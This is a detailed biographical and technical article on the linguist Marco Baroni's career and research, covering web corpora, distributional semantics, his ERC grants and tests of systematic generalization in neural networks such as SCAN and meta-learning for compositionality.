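# Marco Baroni's career in linguistics and AI, from UCLA to ICREA at Pompeu Fabra

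## Posts, grants and collaborators

Marco Baroni is an Italian linguist who studies how machines learn language. Since 2019 he has been a research professor at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. He is employed by ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, which places researchers at universities and institutes across Catalonia. Much of his work concerns neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data.

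According to ICREA's *Marco Baroni*, he builds and examines neural networks that learn parts of a language from realistic data, to find out how much linguistic knowledge the data already contain and how little a learner needs to know beforehand. This is hard to test with children because nobody can control everything a child hears. With a network, a researcher can choose the input and inspect what the network learned. Most of his work involves compositionality, the property of language by which the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts and the way they combine. Someone who knows the words "purple" and "tractor" understands "purple tractor" at first hearing, and Baroni has spent much of his career studying whether a machine can do the same.

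The dates up to Baroni's move to Paris come from his curriculum vitae of February 2018. Later dates come from his speaker biography, *Marco Baroni*, on Underline, a site for conference talks.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | BA in linguistics | University of Padua |
| 1997 and 2000 | MA and PhD in linguistics | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
| 2000–2001 | Computational linguist | Conversay, a speech technology company in Redmond, near Seattle |
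| 2001–2002 | Researcher | Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Vienna |
| 2002–2006 | Tenured researcher | University of Bologna |
| From 2006 | Tenured researcher, then associate professor from 2013 | Center for Mind/Brain Sciences (CIMeC), University of Trento |
| 2016–2021 | Research scientist | Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research, Paris |
| Since 2019 | ICREA research professor | Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona |

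His short biographies are less complete. ICREA's *Baroni, Marco* summarizes the six years between his doctorate and Trento as "several experiences in research and industry", though he spent four of them in the tenured job at Bologna. He worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2021 and joined ICREA in 2019, so he held both positions for about two years. The biography gives only the starting dates, which obscures the overlap. Pompeu Fabra and Facebook France also shared an industrial doctorate from 2019 to 2023, worth €282,600, according to the curriculum vitae of Boleda, his colleague at the university.

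### From phonology to word parts

Baroni first studied the sound patterns of Italian and neighbouring languages. In 1993, while still an undergraduate, he published an article on which consonants can close a syllable in Italian, and a year later one on vowel length in Galeatese, a dialect of Romagna. He later wrote two papers with Laura Vanelli on vowel length in Friulian. He also went from Padua to UCLA for an exchange year, which he dates to 1992/93 in *Marco Baroni*, on UCLA's alumni pages, though his curriculum vitae dates the fellowship a year later. He says on the same page that he liked the year enough to apply for UCLA's doctoral programme, which he entered in 1995.

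Baroni already addressed the later question in one of his phonological papers, where he used the distribution of [s] and [z] in northern Italian as evidence for how the mental lexicon stores prefixed words. An *s* between two vowels is normally voiced [z], as in *casa*, "house", but it can stay voiceless at the start of a stem that follows a prefix, as in *asociale*, "asocial". The pronunciation therefore shows whether a speaker treats a word as a prefix plus a stem or as a single unit.

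Baroni completed his dissertation, *Distributional Cues in Morpheme Discovery: A Computational Model and Empirical Evidence*, at UCLA in 2000. Its subject was how a learner discovers that prefixes exist. A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning, such as *re-* and *heat* in *reheat*. *Distribution-driven morpheme discovery* (Baroni, 2003) describes the learner's problem as working out which strings of the language are affixes and which words can be divided into affixes and other components. *Reheat* can be divided this way, but *reason* cannot, even though it begins with the same two letters. Baroni argued in the dissertation that the distribution of strings over the vocabulary offers cues, because a real prefix appears in front of many different strings that also occur elsewhere. He turned the idea into a program that learns prefixes, presented it to the Linguistic Society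 of America in 2000, and paired the model with empirical evidence.

In Vienna, Baroni turned to a different kind of cue, the similarity between words in both spelling and meaning. *Unsupervised discovery of morphologically related words based on orthographic and semantic similarity* (Baroni, Matiasek and Trost, 2002) describes an algorithm that takes unannotated text and returns a ranked list of word pairs that are probably related in form. It compares spelling by minimum edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must add, drop or change to turn one word into the other. It compares meaning by mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Spelling alone would pair *car* with *care*, and the meaning measure is intended to move such pairs down the list. The method does not assume that words consist of morphemes in a row, and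 it does not count how often an affix recurs. Baroni and his colleagues ran it on German and English.

This small workshop paper marks his move from studying the internal structure of words to studying the contexts in which whole words appear. For the next fifteen years he worked on distributional semantics, which uses the contexts in which a word occurs in large amounts of text to represent its meaning. In Vienna he also gained early experience with word prediction by working on FASTY, a text prediction system for people who rely on communication aids. He worked in particular on predicting the parts of German compound nouns.

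### Bologna, Trento and Paris

Distributional semantics needs a great deal of text, and at Bologna Baroni learned to collect it. He worked in a department for translation, languages and culture, where he taught terminology as well as linguistics, and his main partner was Silvia Bernardini. In 2004 they released BootCaT, a set of tools for building specialised text collections from the web. Two years later they showed how a machine-learning program could tell translated Italian from original Italian. With Adriano Ferraresi and Eros Zanchetta they went on to build the WaCky corpora, linguistically annotated web texts of more than a billion words each in English, French, German and Italian. The article that describes them appeared in 2009, and by early 2018 it was the most cited thing Baroni had written, with 832 citations. (In 2013 he gave a talk at Forlì under the title "My love affair with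 the Web, and why it ended".)

In 2006 Baroni moved to CIMeC, a research centre in Trento for the study of mind and brain, where he worked with a wider range of co-authors. With Brian Murphy and Massimo Poesio, he compared word statistics with recordings of brain activity. With Alessandro Lenci, a linguist at Pisa, he collected descriptions of everyday concepts from sighted people and people blind from birth, which provide evidence about how much a person can learn about the visible world through language alone. He and Lenci also developed a general framework for distributional semantics, *Distributional Memory* (2010). With Roberto Zamparelli and Raffaella Bernardi, he extended the approach from single words to phrases.

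At Facebook he worked with researchers from machine learning and cognitive science. By 2016 he had written a "roadmap towards machine intelligence" with Tomas Mikolov and Armand Joulin, and by early 2018 he was managing a research team of seven. He and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake began to test whether neural networks can apply what they learn to new combinations.

Few linguists of his generation made that move. He credits UCLA, which he says taught him to be bold and original, not to fear change, and to take up the most interesting problems without worrying whether he was "qualified" to tackle them. He said this in an alumni interview, where people tend to praise their school, but his job history fits the description. He left phonology for a speech company within months of his doctorate, and after ten years at Trento he took leave from a permanent post to work for Facebook.

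### The European Research Council grants

The European Research Council (ERC) awards each grant to a named principal investigator rather than to an institution or consortium. Starting Grants go to researchers early in their careers and Advanced Grants to established ones. Baroni has won one of each. A third grant, AMORE, often appears near his name because it belonged to a colleague in the same group who works on related questions.

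His Starting Grant funded COMPOSES, which ran at Trento from 2011 to 2016. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, lists an EU contribution of €1,117,636 and Trento as the only beneficiary. The project aimed to combine two largely separate traditions. Distributional semantics was good at the meanings of content words such as nouns, but it ignored grammatical words and the way phrases are put together. Formal semantics, which analyses meaning using logic, had the opposite strengths. Baroni proposed to represent nouns as word vectors, lists of numbers that record the contexts of a word, and words such as *every* or *the* as functions that take one expression and return a larger one. The program would learn those functions from examples in text.

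Gemma Boleda held AMORE, a €1.5 million Starting Grant, at Pompeu Fabra. It began in 2017 and, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *AMORE*, ended in January 2023. ICREA's *ERC Grants* lists it under Boleda alone. The project concerned reference, the way a phrase picks out a particular thing in the world. A distributional model can represent "box" and "package" as similar in meaning, but it cannot determine whether the two words refer to the same object in a given conversation. Boleda wanted a neural network that could make this distinction.

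The project's home page lists no role for Baroni, and his connection to it looks indirect. *AMORE*, Boleda's research proposal (2016), cites his work with Zamparelli on combining word vectors and his comparison of older vectors with those that neural networks learn. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's project news, Kristina Gulordava joined the AMORE team in February 2018. She had been writing papers with Baroni since 2011. One of Boleda's doctoral students also got an internship at Facebook's AI laboratory while Baroni was working there.

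Baroni's Advanced Grant is for ALiEN, short for "Autonomous Linguistic Emergence in neural Networks". He applied in the 2020 round, whose results came out in April 2021. According to the proposal, neural networks have no standard interface, so engineers who want two of them to cooperate must design a connection by hand. CORDIS's *Deep neural network communication inspired by human language* describes the proposed solution, which is to train many networks to exchange information while they solve a task, let a signalling system emerge, and then teach the best such system to new networks. Researchers call this line of work emergent communication. The plan ended with a trial on a simplified home automation system. The project also aimed to study how communication arises in what the proposal calls a non-human "species".

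*ERC Advanced Grants* (2021) announced €507 million for 209 researchers in ALiEN's round, an average of about €2.4 million each, which gives a guide to the project's size. Grants in the previous round offered up to €2.5 million over five years, according to SOMMa's *ERC Advanced grants*. On the same terms, ALiEN would end in 2026 or 2027. CORDIS's *Autonomous Linguistic Emergence in neural Networks* lists the project's publications up to 2024. They include studies of networks that describe images to one another and several on language models, which are not in the original proposal.

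The ERC sorts applications into panels by discipline. COMPOSES went through the panel for "The Human Mind and its complexity", in the humanities and social sciences, and ALiEN went through the one for computer science. Baroni has remained involved with the human mind panel, serving on it for another ERC scheme, according to ICREA's *Marco Baroni*, a more recent profile.

### Collaborators and prizes

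Several of Baroni's colleagues in Barcelona, including Boleda, had worked with him in Trento. She began publishing with him in 2012, and in 2015 she went to Trento under his supervision on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European award that pays for a researcher to work in another country. Her project, LOVe, was about linking word vectors to objects. She chose his laboratory, according to her summary in CORDIS, because it was a world leader in distributional semantics. A later project, AMORE, took up the same problem on a larger scale. Boleda and Baroni both became ICREA research professors at Pompeu Fabra in 2019. Boleda had headed the Catalan government grants to COLT (Computational Linguistics and Linguistic Theory), a research group there, since 2017. She now co-leads the group, and Baroni belongs to it.

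Germán Kruszewski has worked with Baroni for even longer. He finished a doctorate under Baroni in Trento in 2016, became his postdoctoral researcher at Facebook the next year, and then won a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship at COLT for 2023 to 2025, with Boleda as coordinator. Elia Bruni, who finished his doctorate with Baroni in 2013, held the same kind of fellowship at Pompeu Fabra from 2018 to 2020 and was already there when Baroni arrived.

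Angeliki Lazaridou also completed her doctorate at Trento in 2016. While working on her thesis, she wrote a series of papers with Baroni on connecting words with images. In 2017 she, Alexander Peysakhovich and Baroni published an experiment in which neural networks had to develop their own signals to cooperate, four years before the ERC funded Baroni to pursue that idea in ALiEN. The younger researchers on ALiEN are a mostly new group that includes Roberto Dessì, Francesca Franzon, Emily Cheng, Corentin Kervadec, Matéo Mahaut and Nathanaël Rakotonirina.

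His two best-known prizes, both shared, are for work from his Trento years. *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (2014), written with Bruni and Nam Khanh Tran, adds information from images to word vectors. It won the 2017 IJCAI-JAIR prize for the best recent paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The *Distributional Memory* article, written with Lenci, won the Association for Computational Linguistics' test-of-time award, which is for papers that have proved influential a decade on. Lenci has since won an Advanced Grant of his own. The ERC will pay €2.5 million over five years for language models designed to help explain how people learn and process language (CoLing Lab, 2026).

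## Learning the meaning of words and phrases from text

At Bologna and Trento, between 2002 and 2016, Baroni developed the view that a program can learn much of what words mean from the text around them, and can learn in the same way how those meanings combine. This view rests on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Baroni liked to illustrate the hypothesis with an invented word, "wampimuk". Anyone who reads about a cute little wampimuk asleep behind a tree will take it for a small, harmless mammal, although the sentence doesn't define the word.

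### Collecting enough text

A person can learn something about a new word from one sentence, but the programs of the time needed a great many, and the web was the obvious place to find them. *BootCaT* (Baroni and Bernardini, 2004) describes a procedure that starts from a few terms on a subject. The program sends the terms to Google as automated queries, builds a text collection from the results, extracts new terms from it, and uses those for another round of queries. At the end, it also looks for terms of several words. Baroni and Bernardini tried it on psychiatry in English and Italian. *WebBootCaT*, which describes a version that ran on a web server and needed no installation, reports that others soon used the tools to build large collections of general language as well.

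The much larger WaCky corpora were used to study phrases. Most phrases are rare even when the words in them are common, so a corpus large enough for studying *map* can be too small for *historical map*. For their study of adjectives, *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, Baroni and Zamparelli (2010) combined the English WaCky corpus with Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, for a total of 2.83 billion words. Their method still did worse on the least frequent phrases.

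Baroni later worked on reducing the amount of text needed to learn a word's meaning. In *High-risk learning* (2017), he and Aurélie Herbelot adapted an existing program so that it could learn a new word from two to six sentences. The adapted program did much better than earlier methods at learning words from their definitions, but it relied on vectors it had already learned from a large corpus.

### From contexts to vectors

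The simplest way to build a word vector is to count. In slides for a talk in Moscow, Baroni (2014), in *Composition in distributional semantics*, gives counts of how often nouns occur near other words, among them these:

| | shine | shadow | night |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| moon | 29 | 16 | 22 |
| dog | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Each row is a vector, and one can draw it as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which for counts like these runs from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same direction):

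cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real word vectors have thousands of columns, but with only those for *shine* and *shadow*, the vector for *moon* is (29, 16), *sun* is (45, 15) and *dog* is (0, 10). The cosine between *moon* and *sun* is 0.98, and between *moon* and *dog* it is 0.48.

Raw counts work poorly, partly because very frequent words turn up near everything. Researchers therefore replace each count with a measure of surprise, often pointwise mutual information (PMI), a relative of the measure Baroni had used in Vienna to pair related words:

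PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the probability that word *w* and context *c* occur together. Many researchers then compress the table to a few hundred columns.

By 2010 researchers had built many such tables, usually a new one for each task. In *Distributional Memory*, Baroni and Lenci objected to this because people seem to use a single semantic memory for everything they do with words. They proposed going through the corpus once and storing what it contains as weighted triples of a word, a link and another word. The triple ⟨marine, use, bomb⟩, for example, records that *marine* and *bomb* occur together and that *use* connects them. The links also exclude accidental neighbours. In "The teacher eats a red apple", a program that looks only at nearby words will count *eat* as a context of *red*, though the two have no grammatical connection.

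One can picture the triples as a cube of numbers, with words along two edges and links along the third, and flatten it in different ways. If each row is a single word, *dog* comes out close to *puppy*. If each row is a pair of words, *dog–tail* should come out closer to *car–wheel* than to *dog–animal*, because "have" and "of" link *dog* to *tail* and *car* to *wheel*. Some specialised models scored higher on their own tasks, but the best version of Distributional Memory scored near the top on a wide range of tasks without being tuned for them. Baroni and Lenci thought this generality was worth the slightly lower scores.

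### Adjectives as matrices

None of this explains how a program could represent a phrase that isn't in its training text. The easy solution is to add the vectors of the words, but addition ignores order, so "pandas eat bamboo" and "bamboo eats pandas" get the same vector. Addition also poorly captures how an adjective's meaning changes with its noun. A fake gun is not a gun, and a red Ferrari is red on the outside while a red watermelon is red on the inside.

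Formal semantics had long had an answer to the problem of adjectives. Since Richard Montague's work around 1970, many semanticists had treated an adjective as a function from the meaning of a noun to that of the whole phrase. They had no method for working out what the function for *red* actually is. Baroni and Zamparelli kept the idea and let a program learn the function from text. A noun is a vector **n**, an adjective is a matrix **A** (a square table of numbers), and the vector of the phrase is their product:

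**p** = **A n**

An invented example with two context dimensions shows how this works. Let *white* be the matrix [[0.5, 0], [0.2, 1]], *wall* the vector (3, 1) and *face* the vector (1, 4). Then:

- white wall = (0.5 × 3 + 0 × 1, 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 1) = (1.5, 1.6)
- white face = (0.5 × 1 + 0 × 4, 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 4) = (0.5, 4.2)

The adjective shifts *wall* by (−1.5, +0.6) but *face* by only (−0.5, +0.2). Addition would have moved both nouns by the same amount.

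In practice, the numbers in a matrix come from phrases in the corpus. A program can collect contexts for *red moon* just as it does for *moon*, and comparing them shows how *red* changes the noun's contexts. In Baroni's slides, 90 of the 93 occurrences of *moon* near *blood* are in the phrase *red moon*, but only 11 of the 301 near *shine* are. *Red army* accounts for just 22 of the 454 occurrences of *army* near *blood*, but 18 of the 20 near *Soviet*. Linear regression then finds the one matrix that best turns all the noun vectors into the matching phrase vectors, without any hand-labeled data.

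Baroni and Zamparelli tested the method on 36 adjectives and 26,440 adjective–noun phrases from the corpus. They compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions, so each adjective needed a matrix of 90,000 numbers, which they estimated from between about 200 and somewhat over 1,000 phrases. Because they had so few examples for so many numbers, they used a form of regression that guards against fitting noise. They left each phrase out of the training data in turn, predicted its vector, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their closeness to the prediction. A perfect method would rank the phrase's own observed vector first.

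| Method | Best quarter of phrases: rank at or above | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | 17 | 170 |
| Adding the two vectors | 27 | 257 |
| Using the noun alone | 72 | 448 |
| Multiplying the vectors number by number | 279 | 1,000 or worse |
| One matrix for all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or worse |

The matrices clearly performed best, especially with very common adjectives that have many meanings, such as *new* (median rank 34) and *great* (79). Those words are hard for distributional semantics because they have so little meaning by themselves. Still, for 27% of the phrases, the observed vector was not among the thousand closest to the predicted one.

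Baroni and Zamparelli suspected that in many of these cases the observed vector was inaccurate. The nearest neighbour of the observed vector for *young photo* was *important song*, while that of the predicted vector was *young image*. Their explanation is plausible for rare phrases, whose observed vectors are based on little data, but they judged the examples by eye. It also exposes a weakness of the test, which scores predictions by how well they match the corpus, whether or not the corpus represents the meaning well.

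The same method extends to parts of words, which brought Baroni back to the subject of his dissertation. A program can learn a matrix for *re-* from pairs such as *try* and *retry*, then apply it to other verbs. Baroni and Marco Marelli used such matrices to compute vectors for invented words, and measures taken from those vectors predicted which words people would find acceptable. For example, people accept *sketchable* more readily than *happenable* or *windowist*.

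### What COMPOSES could and could not do

The ERC project COMPOSES extended the approach from adjectives to longer phrases and simple sentences. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the system could match "fallacy" with "false belief" and identify "rapid social change" as more natural than "social rapid change". It could also distinguish sensible phrases, such as "legendary province", from nonsensical ones, such as "residential steak", even though neither example occurred in the training text. The vectors of sensible new phrases tend to be close to those of many other words and phrases, while the vectors of nonsensical ones have fewer neighbors.

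The project also dealt with simple inferences. A parrot is a pet, and so is a green parrot, but a dead parrot may not be, even though it is still a parrot in some sense. A system must learn which modifiers affect membership in which categories. Inference remained difficult for word vectors, which record that two expressions are related but not whether one follows from the other. "There is no little boy playing in the kitchen" shares most of its words with "a little boy is playing in the kitchen" but contradicts it. *Deriving Boolean structures from distributional vectors* (2015), by Kruszewski, Denis Paperno and Baroni, addresses this by mapping the vectors onto a logical structure in which one can check whether one meaning includes another. The method performed about as well as a strong standard classifier.

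Baroni's 2014 slides report how well the system performed. When it looked for a single noun to paraphrase a phrase, the right one had a median rank of 11 among 20,000. When it looked for a phrase to paraphrase a noun, it produced "legal authority" for *jurisdiction*, but also "fantastic camera" for *zoom*. It translated 21% of adjective–noun phrases correctly from English into Italian and 32% from Italian into English. On one test of sentence similarity, it would have placed 25th among 89 entries in a 2012 competition. These were respectable results for a system that built sentences from word statistics, but far from the "truly human-like meaning comprehension abilities" CORDIS gives as the aim.

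Baroni (2015) gave a more modest account in *Singing Hamsters and Talking Machines*, saying that COMPOSES handled only very local effects of context. A listener can interpret "white face" just by knowing how faces are white, but interpreting "the white cat moved first" requires knowing which cat the speaker means, which may take the whole conversation and a view of the room. He wrote that nobody could yet program this in any general way, and that it would be a while before anyone had a meaningful conversation with a vacuum cleaner. He also invited readers who thought Apple's Siri understood language to try talking to it about singing hamsters.

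OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and by 2026 language models can hold long conversations on almost any subject and work out from earlier remarks or a picture which cat someone means. Their success supports Baroni's view that text contains a great deal of meaning. It gives less support to the design of COMPOSES, because these models learn by predicting words and don't have a separate matrix for each adjective.

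### Counting against predicting

Baroni had encountered the prediction approach while COMPOSES was still running. In this approach, a program starts with random vectors and gradually changes them until they are good at predicting which words occur together, instead of counting contexts and then adjusting the counts. The version he tested, part of the free toolkit word2vec, adds up the vectors of the words on either side of a gap and uses the sum to predict the missing word, so words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors.

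Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, compared 36 sets of count vectors with 48 sets of prediction vectors, all from the same 2.8 billion words, on 14 benchmarks. They admit that, as experienced users of count vectors, they were annoyed by the excitement over the new method and secretly hoped to find that it was all hype. Prediction won on 13 of the benchmarks and tied on one. A selection of the scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect, shows the margins:

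| Benchmark | Count, best settings for the task | Prediction, best settings for the task | Count, worst settings overall | Prediction, worst settings overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of word pairs (MEN) | 72 | 80 | 21 | 68 |
| Synonyms (TOEFL) | 76 | 91 | 49 | 71 |
| Sorting nouns into categories (Almuhareb–Poesio) | 66 | 75 | 24 | 65 |
| Typical subjects and objects of verbs (McRae) | 27 | 28 | −10 | 20 |
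| Analogies | 49 | 68 | 1 | 27 |

The columns for the worst settings matter as much as the others, because poorly chosen settings lowered scores far less with prediction than with counting. Baroni and colleagues recommended that anyone who needed word vectors switch to prediction, but cautioned that training by prediction did not guarantee good vectors. An older and popular set of prediction vectors, by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, scored only 57 on MEN and 56 on the synonyms.

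A year later, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, argued that much of the gap came from settings that had little to do with prediction. Levy and Goldberg had already shown that another method in word2vec, at its optimum, gives word and context vectors whose product equals the PMI of the pair minus a constant. It therefore uses nearly the same information as the count models. Word2vec also contains several refinements, some of which its developers mentioned only in passing. One gives less weight to rare contexts, which corrects a known fault of PMI. Levy and colleagues applied these refinements to count vectors, built 672 sets of vectors by four methods, and tuned each method on data separate from the test.

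Prediction no longer had a general advantage. Compressed count vectors did as well as word2vec on word similarity, or slightly better, except when the program used very wide contexts. Prediction kept a large lead on only one test, a set of grammatical analogies such as *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*. On three of six similarity tests, tuning helped more than using a corpus seven times as large, though the extra text did improve results on the analogy tests.

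Levy and colleagues attribute the earlier result to an uneven comparison, because word2vec had its recommended settings while the count models had plain ones. In particular, they blame a standard way of compressing count vectors that lowers scores sharply. Compression cannot explain the whole result, since the best count model in the 2014 comparison used none, but a count model with better compression might have scored higher. The claim that prediction is a better way to extract meaning from text did not hold up, though the practical advice of 2014 held up reasonably well because word2vec worked well without further tuning.

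### Images and wider contexts

Both kinds of vector come from text alone, and an old objection holds that nobody can learn what words mean only from other words. A program may place *banana* close to *mango* without connecting either word to actual fruit. Text is also incomplete because writers leave out what everyone can see. Baroni took the objection seriously, and he and Elia Bruni supplemented the vectors with features extracted automatically from images.

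The benefit of adding images is hard to measure with ordinary word tests. Bruni's vectors from text and images held the best score on MEN, 76, until the text-only prediction vectors of Baroni and colleagues reached 80. Better use of text had made up for the missing pictures, at least for judging how closely two words are related. But a program needs images to connect words with things. In *From Visual Attributes to Adjectives* (2015), Angeliki Lazaridou, Baroni and two colleagues trained a program to map pictures of objects to the vectors of nouns. The program could then also label the pictures with adjectives such as *furry*, without training on any pictures labeled with adjectives.

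*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) tests the use of wider context, the other gap Baroni had named in 2015. It contains 10,022 passages from novels. Readers can guess the last word of each from the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone. In one, a man asks, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a …?" The missing word is *miscarriage*, which readers can guess only from the earlier lines about an unplanned baby and the fear of losing it.

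The team discarded every passage whose last word was even slightly likely under any of four simple language models. It then kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word exactly from the full passage and up to ten others, with three tries each, failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 remained.

The best language model of the time got 0.1% of the words right, and an LSTM, a network that carries a memory forward as it processes text, got none. Picking a random capitalized word from the passage did better, at 7.3%, because nearly half of the answers are names. The LSTM got 21.9% right on unfiltered passages from the same novels, so its failure was not simply due to a bad model. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that their filter biased the test against standard language models, but people could still solve it. The researchers guessed that success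 would require a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about its contents.

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 86% of the words right after seeing a few examples. GPT-3 is a Transformer, a design that relates all the words of its input to one another, so it can use the whole passage without a separate memory store. Paperno and colleagues had mentioned attention, the mechanism behind this, only as one possible improvement. Their hunch about memory applies better to long texts in which the facts keep changing. In *MemoryPrompt* (2024), Nathanaël Rakotonirina and Baroni added a small memory network to a language model and tested how well it kept track of repeated updates to facts. The combined model outperformed much larger models that had access to the entire history.

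## Whether neural networks can combine what they learn

In COMPOSES, Baroni and his colleagues decided in advance how words combine. They represented an adjective as a matrix, which the program multiplied by a noun's vector. At Facebook he worked with networks that had no such rule built in and asked whether they would still learn systematic generalization, the ability to apply a learned rule correctly to new combinations of familiar parts.

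In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a theory of the mind must explain how people combine what they learn. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that handles symbols by rule builds both sentences from the same parts, which explains why the two abilities go together. A neural network can in principle learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best describe how the brain implements a symbolic system.

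### A kindergarten for machines

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, planned a machine that would learn new concepts through communication, at about the same speed as a person with similar knowledge. They put communication first because a machine that does complex work is useless if nobody can tell it what to do or understand its results. Language would also give the machine access to most of what people have written down, from mathematics treatises to cookery books.

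The machine would start in a simulated "kindergarten" made entirely of text, like an old adventure game. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards, a scripted Environment responds to simple orders, and the Learner must learn to deal with both. The tasks build on one another. Once the Learner can find an apple and bring it home, it should need only one example to do the same with one apple and two bananas, and then store the whole routine under the name "prepare breakfast". Mikolov and colleagues thought existing methods fell short because those methods could not store skills in long-term memory and combine them.

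Mikolov and colleagues admitted that they had no concrete design for the Learner. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), which compares routes to human-level AI, likewise finds no concrete suggestions for some critical elements. They did suggest some properties, including that the machine should grow as it learned. They doubted that a network of fixed size and immense capacity would develop the right structure, but developers built the language models of the 2020s in roughly that way. Their description of the finished machine has proved more accurate. It includes an assistant that searches the web for an elderly woman, and programs that people write by describing them in ordinary language.

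In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) turned part of the plan into tasks that researchers could run. In the simplest set, the learner receives a description of a class of letter strings and must decide whether a given string belongs to it. ABAB fits the description "AB or CD" but not "AB and CF", which requires both pieces. Everything arrives one bit at a time, so the learner must first discover that bits form letters and letters form messages. Later tasks reuse earlier skills, and eventually the learner must produce strings as well as judge them. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that no existing method could solve even these tasks without astronomical amounts of training.

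### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, simplified CommAI's navigation tasks into a test of systematic generalization alone. They presented it at a machine learning conference in 2018. The data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
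| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The networks were recurrent, meaning they read the command one word at a time and then output the actions one by one. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions, including LSTMs, and varied which commands they left out of the training data.

| Commands kept for the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
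| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

On the random split, each test command is new as a whole, but its parts occur many times in training. The network can recombine these parts, and its accuracy was about 93% even when it was trained on only 4% of the commands.

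The length split gives the network less help. Its training examples include every word it needs, but no answers as long as those in the test. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to continue to the correct length, the best model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

The split by a new verb comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The network learned "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. When it then had to carry out "jump twice", it almost always failed. It did much better with "turn left", because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". Even then it made strange errors. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

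The training data may not have shown the network that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni checked this by adding some combinations with "jump" to the data. Adding eight raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The gradual improvement looks like learning from examples, since a learner that had grasped the rule for "twice" would not need to see it again with each verb. Similarly, in a small translation experiment, a network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" after a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation.

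Lake and Baroni concluded that these networks generalize well when new examples resemble old ones, but do not extract systematic rules. They thought this might help explain why networks need so much training data.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. This is a fair complaint about the "turn left" split, where the networks succeeded largely because they had already been exposed to the action, but it doesn't change the fact that networks failed on "jump". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), by João Loula, Baroni and Lake, avoids the problem of a verb seen only in isolation by testing new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words the network has already seen in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which summarizes the follow-ups, the networks generalized considerably more in that setting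 but still did not learn compositionally. Dessì and Baroni then tried convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, and these scored better but made equally unsystematic errors.

### People and a network on the same task

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni had proposed one remedy, training a network on many different tasks governed by similar rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), they reported that this had worked. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality.

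In the experiment, 25 people learned an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Some words name a colour: *dax* is red, *wif* green and *lug* blue. Others are functions. *Fep* repeats the colour before it three times, so *dax fep* is red red red. *Wif blicket dax* is green red green. *Kiki* reverses the order, so *dax kiki lug* is blue red. The participants saw 14 examples and then had to work out 10 new instructions.

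The network was a small standard Transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. It trained on 100,000 invented languages, each with its own colours and functions, each time receiving a set of examples and a question. Because the meanings kept changing, the network could not rely on a memorized dictionary and had to work them out from the examples. During the test it received examples from a new language, but its connection strengths no longer changed.

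| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions answered by the rules | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The stronger evidence of systematic behaviour is that their most systematic network got every instruction right when it gave its single most probable answer.

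Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN, where an ordinary Transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, while one trained on versions of SCAN with the word meanings swapped got 0.22% wrong. On the split by length, the new method had a 100% error rate. They explain that their method helps when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the sentences are new, but not when the kind of task is unfamiliar.

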